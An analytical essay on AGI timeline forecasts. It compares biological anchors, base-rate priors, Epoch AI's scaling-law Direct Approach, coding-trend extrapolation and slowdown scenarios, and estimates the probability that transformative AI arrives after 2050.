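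Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that Cotra understated the uncertainty. Cotra used single values for the halving times of the price of computation and of the amount required, when each should have been a distribution that changes over time. Varying them would move probability from the middle years to earlier and later ones. This would barely change the after-2050 figure for a forecast that already splits nearly evenly at 2050, but it would raise the 25% in the last row of the table above.

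### Is computation what holds AI back?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described the model as a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, will continue. If computers keep getting cheaper for long enough, every requirement becomes affordable, even the one based on evolution. Cotra did expect prices to level off after falling by six orders of magnitude, but not until well after 2050.

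An earlier stall would raise the probability of arrival after 2050. If prices stopped falling in 2035, a dollar in 2050 would buy 1/64 as much computation as she assumed, and at 13 or 14 points per factor of ten, the 54% would rise to nearly 80%. With the faster algorithms of the last row, the 25% would rise only to about 35%. Astral Codex Ten replies that any forecast has background assumptions of this kind, and that AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law matters. The second point depends on AI arriving early, so it does not address what happens if AI arrives later.

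A more basic doubt is whether cheap computation is enough. The 10% weight on "none of these suffices" would probably seem low to the XPT teams that expected AGI to need a conceptual breakthrough. In defence of the model, Epoch AI points out that researchers had proposed many of today's successful methods decades before they worked well, and that these methods became competitive only once there was enough computing power. By its figures, the computation used in training had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, while algorithms had become about 44 times as efficient since 2012. This is good evidence that a lack of computation used to limit progress, but weaker evidence about the coming decades, when a lack of data, reliable testing or permission to deploy might limit it first.

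It is also unclear how much algorithmic progress depends on growth in computation. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, identifies as an open question in the debate about self-improving AI whether the most important algorithmic advances show their value in small models or only at large scale. If small experiments are enough, algorithms can keep improving after spending reaches its ceiling, and the probability of arrival after 2050 is lower than a model with slowing growth implies. If the advances need large runs, a slowdown in hardware also slows algorithms, and a stall in 2035 would have a worse effect than the 64-fold loss alone.

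A lag between affordable training and wide use raises the after-2050 probability, as it did for the ESPAI dates. By linear interpolation between Cotra's figures for 2030 and 2050, the probability would rise from 54% to 73% if a ten-year lag were certain, and to about 60% if there were a one-in-three chance of one.

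## Models built on historical base rates, scaling laws and trend lines

Biological anchors depend on a guess about how much computation is equivalent to a brain's training. Other forecasters use evidence from outside biology. A forecast based on how long ambitious research projects take gives about a 90% probability that AGI arrives after 2050. Extrapolating scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with size, gives 15% to 30%, and a forecaster who extends the recent trend in AI's coding ability gives less than 25%. These models differ mainly in the evidence they use and in how long they assume recent growth will continue.

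### Sixty-four years without AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and asked what probability this person should give to AGI by some later date. Since 1956 the person has received only yearly figures on researchers and computation, and the news that nobody has built AGI. Davidson defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost.

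He treated every year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, the classic method for such problems, puts the chance of success on the next trial after n failures at 1/(n + 2). After the 64 failed years from 1957 to 2020, that gives 1/66 for 2021, a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 and about a 32% chance by 2050. But the rule gives 1/2 when there have been no failures yet, so in 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years.

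Davidson replaced the 1/2 with a first-trial probability of 1/N, where N is large. After n failures, the next trial then succeeds with probability 1/(N + n), and the chance that the next m trials all fail is

(1 − 1/(N+n)) × (1 − 1/(N+n+1)) × … = (N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1),

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. With N = 300, 64 failures and the 30 years from 2021 to 2050, this is 363/393, so 92% of the probability lies after 2050.

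The choice of N matters most. Davidson considered four groups of comparable cases and gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years. All of them succeeded, so he adjusted for the failures missing from the list and estimated a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. Technologies that transformed work and society are much rarer. If the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions are the only two, the first-trial probability should be below about 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures suggest 1/170, but he doubted that proving a theorem resembles building AGI.

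He favored a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 97% to 84% chance of arrival after 2050. At 1/50, the highest value he thought anyone could easily justify, the chance is still 79%.

The 64 years of failure have little effect on these numbers. With a starting chance of 1/300 per year, the yearly chance falls only from 0.33% to 0.27% by 2021. A person who ends up with 92% was already nearly that sceptical in 1956, and Davidson concluded that the lack of AGI so far is weak evidence that it is far away. The failures substantially lower the estimates only of people who started out optimistic.

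He gave an odd example of this in the comments on the forum post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*. Someone starts with 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule. By 2020 their probability that AGI is impossible has risen to 92%, because Laplace's rule made so many years without AGI very unlikely, and they give AGI only a 1.6% chance by 2036. Lowering the first-trial probability from Laplace's 1/2 to 1/100 raises that chance to 6.3%.

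### Counting researchers and computation instead of years

Davidson also defined trials by growth in research inputs, because a calendar year is a crude unit for a field that was far larger in 2020 than in 1960. According to a summary by Open Philanthropy, which published the work, research fields typically grow by about 4% a year, so a 4% increase in AI researchers counts as one trial. Growth of 11% a year, his preferred estimate, makes nearly three trials a year. Judging by progress in image recognition, a 1% increase in researchers seemed to help about as much as a 5% increase in computation, so a 20% increase in the computation used in the largest training run also counts as one trial.

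The next table applies the formula with N = 300 to all three units. It uses Davidson's assumptions that researcher growth falls to 4% after 2036, and that spending on the largest run reaches $1 billion by 2036 and then stays level while computation keeps getting cheaper.

| Unit of a trial | Failures to 2020 (derived) | Trials 2021–2050 (derived) | AGI by 2036 | After-2050 probability (derived) |
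|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 64 | 30 | 4% | 92% |
| 4% more researchers | 176 | 58 | 8% | 89% |
| 20% more computation | about 220 | about 76 | about 10% | 87% |

Davidson's final estimate based on computation was 15% by 2036, because he mixed in two estimates of the computation required, one based on the human brain and the other on evolution. This leaves a probability of at most 85% for arrival after 2050.

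His overall forecast averages the three units and assigns an initial 10% probability to AGI being impossible. It gives 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, and Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, gives 13% by 2060. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives about 11% by 2050. That leaves about 89% for after 2050 or never, of which 9 points fall between 2051 and 2100 and 80 after 2100 or never. His most aggressive inputs give 35% by 2100, which leaves at least 65% for after 2050 or never.

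These figures date from the end of 2020, and AGI in Davidson's sense had not arrived by the end of 2025. He calculated that those five years without AGI would alone cut the chance by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. The same adjustment lowers the 2050 figure from 11% to about 8%, so the after-2050 probability rises to about 92%.

Computation has grown faster than Davidson forecast, but this barely changes the result. Computation per training run grew roughly 400-fold from GPT-3 in 2020 to the largest runs of 2025, which counts as about 33 trials, against about 17 at Davidson's pace. If that growth continues to 2030 and computation then grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, there will be 63 more trials by 2050, and the formula gives a 90% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then. Faster growth adds trials, but the extra trials since 2020 have all failed, which lowers the estimated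 chance that each later one succeeds.

### What a base rate cannot know

The person in isolation has never seen an AI system, so the method ignores how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is approaching. Davidson listed this as the main limitation, and some people would call the missing evidence the most important available. In 2021 he thought the omission made the near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems fell so far short of AGI. In 2026 it probably makes them too low.

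Lowering the 92% probability of no AGI by 2050 to 50% would take evidence about 12 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2050 as if it does not. A reader might well think that programs that complete hours-long software tasks are such evidence, since they would probably not exist after 70 years of research if AGI were centuries away. Someone who thinks they would exist in either case has no reason to change their estimate. The method gives a sensible starting estimate, but it can't settle how much this evidence should change it.

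The method also treats 1957 as the most likely single year for success, which is implausible. Davidson tried versions in which AGI needs several independent breakthroughs, making early success nearly impossible. With the probability of success over the first 100 years held fixed, these versions raised the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to between 5% and 7%, too small an increase to change the 2050 estimate much.

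One reader of the forum post suspected double counting. We know that AGI is "highly ambitious" partly because nobody has built it in 65 years, so it seems wrong to choose a low first-trial probability because AGI is ambitious and then lower it again because of those failures. Davidson replied that a machine able to automate nearly all labor would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, but he accepted that knowing about the failures might have made his range too conservative. In the figures above, raising the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/100 lowers the after-2050 probability by eight percentage points.

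### A scaling law as a ceiling

Epoch AI's Direct Approach starts from what the person in isolation cannot see, the steady improvement of language models as developers make them bigger. Researchers have fitted this improvement with the formula

L = E + A · N^(−α) + B · D^(−β).

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), N here is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that no model can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. As N and D grow, L falls towards E.

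The gap L − E measures how far the model's writing differs from a person's. Each token gives an ideal judge, on average, that much evidence about whether a human or the model wrote the text, so the judge needs a longer text when the gap is smaller. Epoch AI's researchers reasoned that if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from real ones, the model can probably do scientific work, and that cheap scientific work would transform the economy. The scaling law then gives the amount of computation such a model needs.

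In a rough calculation with Epoch AI's central values, an expert should need about 21,000 tokens to spot the machine. Epoch AI estimates that people need about 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge, so an ideal judge should need about 400. Reaching ten-to-one odds takes evidence of ln 10, or about 2.3, so the gap has to shrink to about 2.3 / 400, or 0.006, per token. The combination of parameters and data that achieves this with the least compute takes about 10^34 FLOP.

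Epoch AI treats such a figure as a soft upper bound because imitating human text token by token may be an inefficient way to produce good reasoning. It therefore moves every estimate two-sevenths of the way, on a logarithmic scale, towards 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run when it built the model. This lowers an estimate of 10^34 FLOP to about 2 × 10^31.

The result is extremely sensitive to the length of text. With these exponents, a text ten times longer raises the requirement about three-million-fold, or 45,000-fold after the adjustment. Epoch AI's 80% range for the length, which comes from a poll of its own staff, is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Across that range, the requirement varies by about 13 orders of magnitude, the same as the gap between the lowest and highest of Cotra's biological anchors. After the adjustment, it still varies by nine or ten. The slowness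 of the human judges, which Epoch AI calls perhaps the most subjective input, adds more uncertainty. The Direct Approach is therefore hardly more precise than the biological anchors, though it relies on guesses about readers rather than brains.

The rest of the model works like biological anchors and finds the year in which developers can afford the required compute. In the written specification, spending on the largest run grows by about 63% each year, algorithms become about 2.3 times as efficient, and specialised chips add a factor of about 1.3. Together, these increase effective compute nearly fivefold a year, before counting general improvements in chips. At that rate, it takes nine years to get from about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 to 2 × 10^31, and general improvements in chips shorten that time.

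Hadshar reports that the May 2023 version had a median of 2036 and a 30% probability of arrival after 2050. The current median is 2029, and the after-2050 probability has halved to 15%, largely because of the modellers' choices about how to read data they already had. Epoch AI made two changes that brought the date forward. In July 2023 it added the adjustment for the upper bound, and in October it began to extrapolate spending from all significant training runs instead of only the largest, which raised the assumed growth.

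The model's output shows what follows if the trends continue, and Epoch AI warns that this isn't its researchers' all-things-considered view. The output also excludes any delay between training a system and using it widely.

Hadshar also ran the model with the XPT forecasters' answers on spending, hardware and algorithms. The model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts', which leaves at least 47% and 35% for after 2050. The two groups' own forecasts of explosive growth by 2070 were much lower, at 3.8% and 16%, so their low spending forecasts explain only part of their scepticism. The rest must come from doubting that a model of the required size would transform the economy, or from understanding the event differently.

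Forecasters have long tried to date AGI by estimating when enough computation will be available for it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this method to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 expected AGI in 2010, when computers would match the brain's operations per second. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used the same method and expected AGI in the late 2020s. Computers have become cheaper at roughly the expected pace, and most of the disagreement has been about how much computation AGI requires.

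### Extending the trend in coding

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, starts its forecasts from what AI systems can do. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

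The evidence Kokotajlo and Lifland trust most is the trend in METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete. Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5, down from the 5.5 months both had estimated earlier. Kokotajlo also reduced, from three years to one, the length of task that an automated coder needs to complete with 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

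Extending the trend gives a later date than his median of mid-2028. The best model in April 2026 managed tasks of about 1.5 hours at 80% success, and a working year of about 2,000 hours is a little over ten doublings longer. At four months per doubling, the trend reaches a working year in autumn 2029. His date is more than a year earlier, probably because the project's model also includes AI speeding up AI research. The same trend reaches his old requirement of three years' work in spring 2030.

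The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its April 2025 model had, and *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes most of the shift to better modelling of AI research rather than to new evidence. The April 2026 update moved the date about a year and a half earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, and the dates became slightly earlier again.

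An automated coder is not transformative AI, since a company could stop needing programmers years before machines can do the work of a surgeon or diplomat. The AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will match the best human experts at nearly all mental work. In April, its medians for that milestone moved about a year and a half earlier too.

These medians are a poor guide to the chance of arrival after 2050. With a median of 2030 and a constant hazard rate, that chance would be less than 2%, but the forecasters' own distributions put it much higher. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for artificial superintelligence were 2027 and 2195, and Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. Kokotajlo also gave a 24% chance that expert-level AI would not have arrived by January 2037. A smooth curve from that 24% to the 10% chance that superintelligence will not have arrived by 2195 gives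 about 18% at the end of 2050. This is probably a little high for expert-level AI, because superintelligence comes later, but it is still about ten times the constant-rate estimate.

### How an early median can leave a large late share

A reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog partly explains that long tail. Growth in computation and human research labor is projected to slow over time. If progress depends on that growth, the hazard rate falls when the growth ends, and the years after about 2030 bring much less progress than the years before.

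The effect on 2050 can be very large. The table assumes that nothing has arrived by the end of 2026.

| Chance of arrival in each year | Median | After-2050 probability |
|---|---|---|
| 8% throughout | 2035 | 14% |
| 8% to 2032, then 2% | 2042 | 42% |
| 15% throughout | 2031 | 2% |
| 15% to 2031, then 2% | 2031 | 30% |

The last two rows have the same median, but the forecaster who expects a slowdown puts fifteen times as much probability after 2050 as the one who assumes a steady 15% chance per year. If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2031, the forecaster with the steady 15% puts 5% probability on arrival after 2050, while the one who expects a slowdown puts 68%.

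The Direct Approach produces a curve with the same shape, although it is far from pessimistic. The curve implies a hazard rate of about 5% a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 1% a year between 2051 and 2100.

Spending is the clearest limit. Epoch AI estimates that the most the world will spend on one training run is between 0.014% and 1.5% of its output, or $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at 2023 output. If spending doubles every year from $61 million in 2023, it reaches the lower figure in 2031 and the higher one around 2038. If it grows 63% a year, it reaches them in 2034 and 2044. Once it reaches the ceiling, spending can grow only as fast as the economy. These shares are guesses, but raising the ceiling tenfold would postpone the end of yearly doubling by only a little over three years.

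Gains from better algorithms may also run out. Epoch AI put a limit on the total gain, with a median of about 10^5. Progress at its assumed pace would reach that limit around 2036. Nobody has measured the limit, so the number comes from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, and progress could stop well before it or continue far past it.

The limit on research staff works more gradually. Davidson uses a standard economic model of research,

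dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ,

in which A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers, and δ and φ are constants, with φ below 1. In this model, the growth of A depends on how fast the total of all past research grows. While the number of researchers rises by 11% a year, so does that total. If the number levels off in 2030, the total keeps growing, but by only 5% a year in 2040 and 3.4% in 2050. Progress doesn't stop, but two-thirds of the growth behind it has gone.

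A hazard rate can fall even if computation never runs short. Suppose a forecaster is 60% confident that current methods lead to transformative AI. She puts the chance of its arrival at 20% a year if they do and 0.5% a year if they don't, which gives a median of 2034. By 2050, transformative AI has arrived in nearly all the futures in which current methods work, so the remaining probability comes mostly from the 40% in which they don't. She is left with a 36% chance of arrival after 2050, and her hazard rate has fallen from 12% a year to under 1%. Allowing for a shortage of computation, as Astral Codex Ten does, makes the tail longer still.

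### Whether AI research by AI fills the gap

The main reply to these arguments is that AI can supply the missing growth. Companies can't hire 11% more good researchers every year forever, but they can run more copies of a system that does research. In the economic model above, L would then grow with computation instead of with the number of graduates, and better algorithms would let the same chips run more copies. Epoch AI's model assumes the world economy grows about 2% a year whatever AI does, but AI that automates a tenth of all work would raise output and so increase what companies can spend on training.

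Epoch AI partly accepts this point. It notes that purely extrapolative models like the Direct Approach can overstate the likelihood of especially long timelines compared with models that represent the economic forces behind the trends.

The chance that transformative AI arrives after 2050 depends on whether automated research arrives before spending levels off. If it arrives while spending is still rising quickly, it can replace spending as the source of growth, and the hazard rate stays high or increases. If spending levels off first, researchers have to reach automation with the slower growth that remains. Lifland's median for the automated coder is mid-2030, and growth in spending could run out in 2031 to 2034 at the lower end of Epoch AI's range, so on his forecast the two could come close together. Kokotajlo's median is two years earlier.

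Automating the programmers may not be enough, since research also needs experiments and data. Davidson, now a researcher at Forethought, argued in September 2026 that data bottlenecks will slow an intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop of AI improving AI, but will not prevent it. That argument applies once AI can do the research, so it does little to answer forecasters who doubt that AI will get that far before growth slows.

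So the argument is consistent with both an early median and a large probability that transformative AI arrives after 2050. Someone who gives two-to-one odds that automated research arrives in time, and puts the chance of arrival after 2050 at 2% if it does and 68% if it doesn't, has an overall probability of 24% after 2050. That is close to what several people with early medians report.

### A deliberate slowdown

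The AI Futures Project bases its dates on the assumption that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. By autumn 2026, some of the companies' leaders wanted to pace development instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators within the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needs pacing. In August, Lifland and four colleagues at the AI Futures Project published "How to pace the US frontier", a set of tentative proposals for domestic regulation.

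Such steps govern speed and oversight, and could add a delay of anywhere from a few months to decades. A fixed delay moves the whole curve later, as does the lag between capability and wide use.

| Forecast without a delay | No delay | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% a year throughout | 14% | 16% | 21% | 31% |
| 8% a year to 2032, then 2% | 42% | 44% | 47% | 52% |
| Direct Approach, current version | 15% | 17% | 20% | 25% |

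A two-year delay barely changes the after-2050 probability on any of these curves. A ten-year delay roughly doubles it for a forecaster who expects steady progress, but adds much less for one who already expects a slowdown, because she gave little probability to the years that the delay pushes past 2050. Most forecasters would also reduce these increases to allow for the chance that no delay happens. With a 30% chance of a ten-year delay and a 70% chance of none, the 14% in the first row becomes 19%.

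Moving the whole curve assumes that all progress stops during the limit. If the limit covered only the largest training runs, chip makers could still improve their products and researchers could still test ideas on small models, so developers would resume with better chips and methods. If a ten-year limit therefore delayed arrival by only four years, the 14% would rise to 19% instead of 31%. A limit that also covered chip production and research staff would cause a delay closer to the full ten years, but governments would have to enforce it across many more companies and countries.
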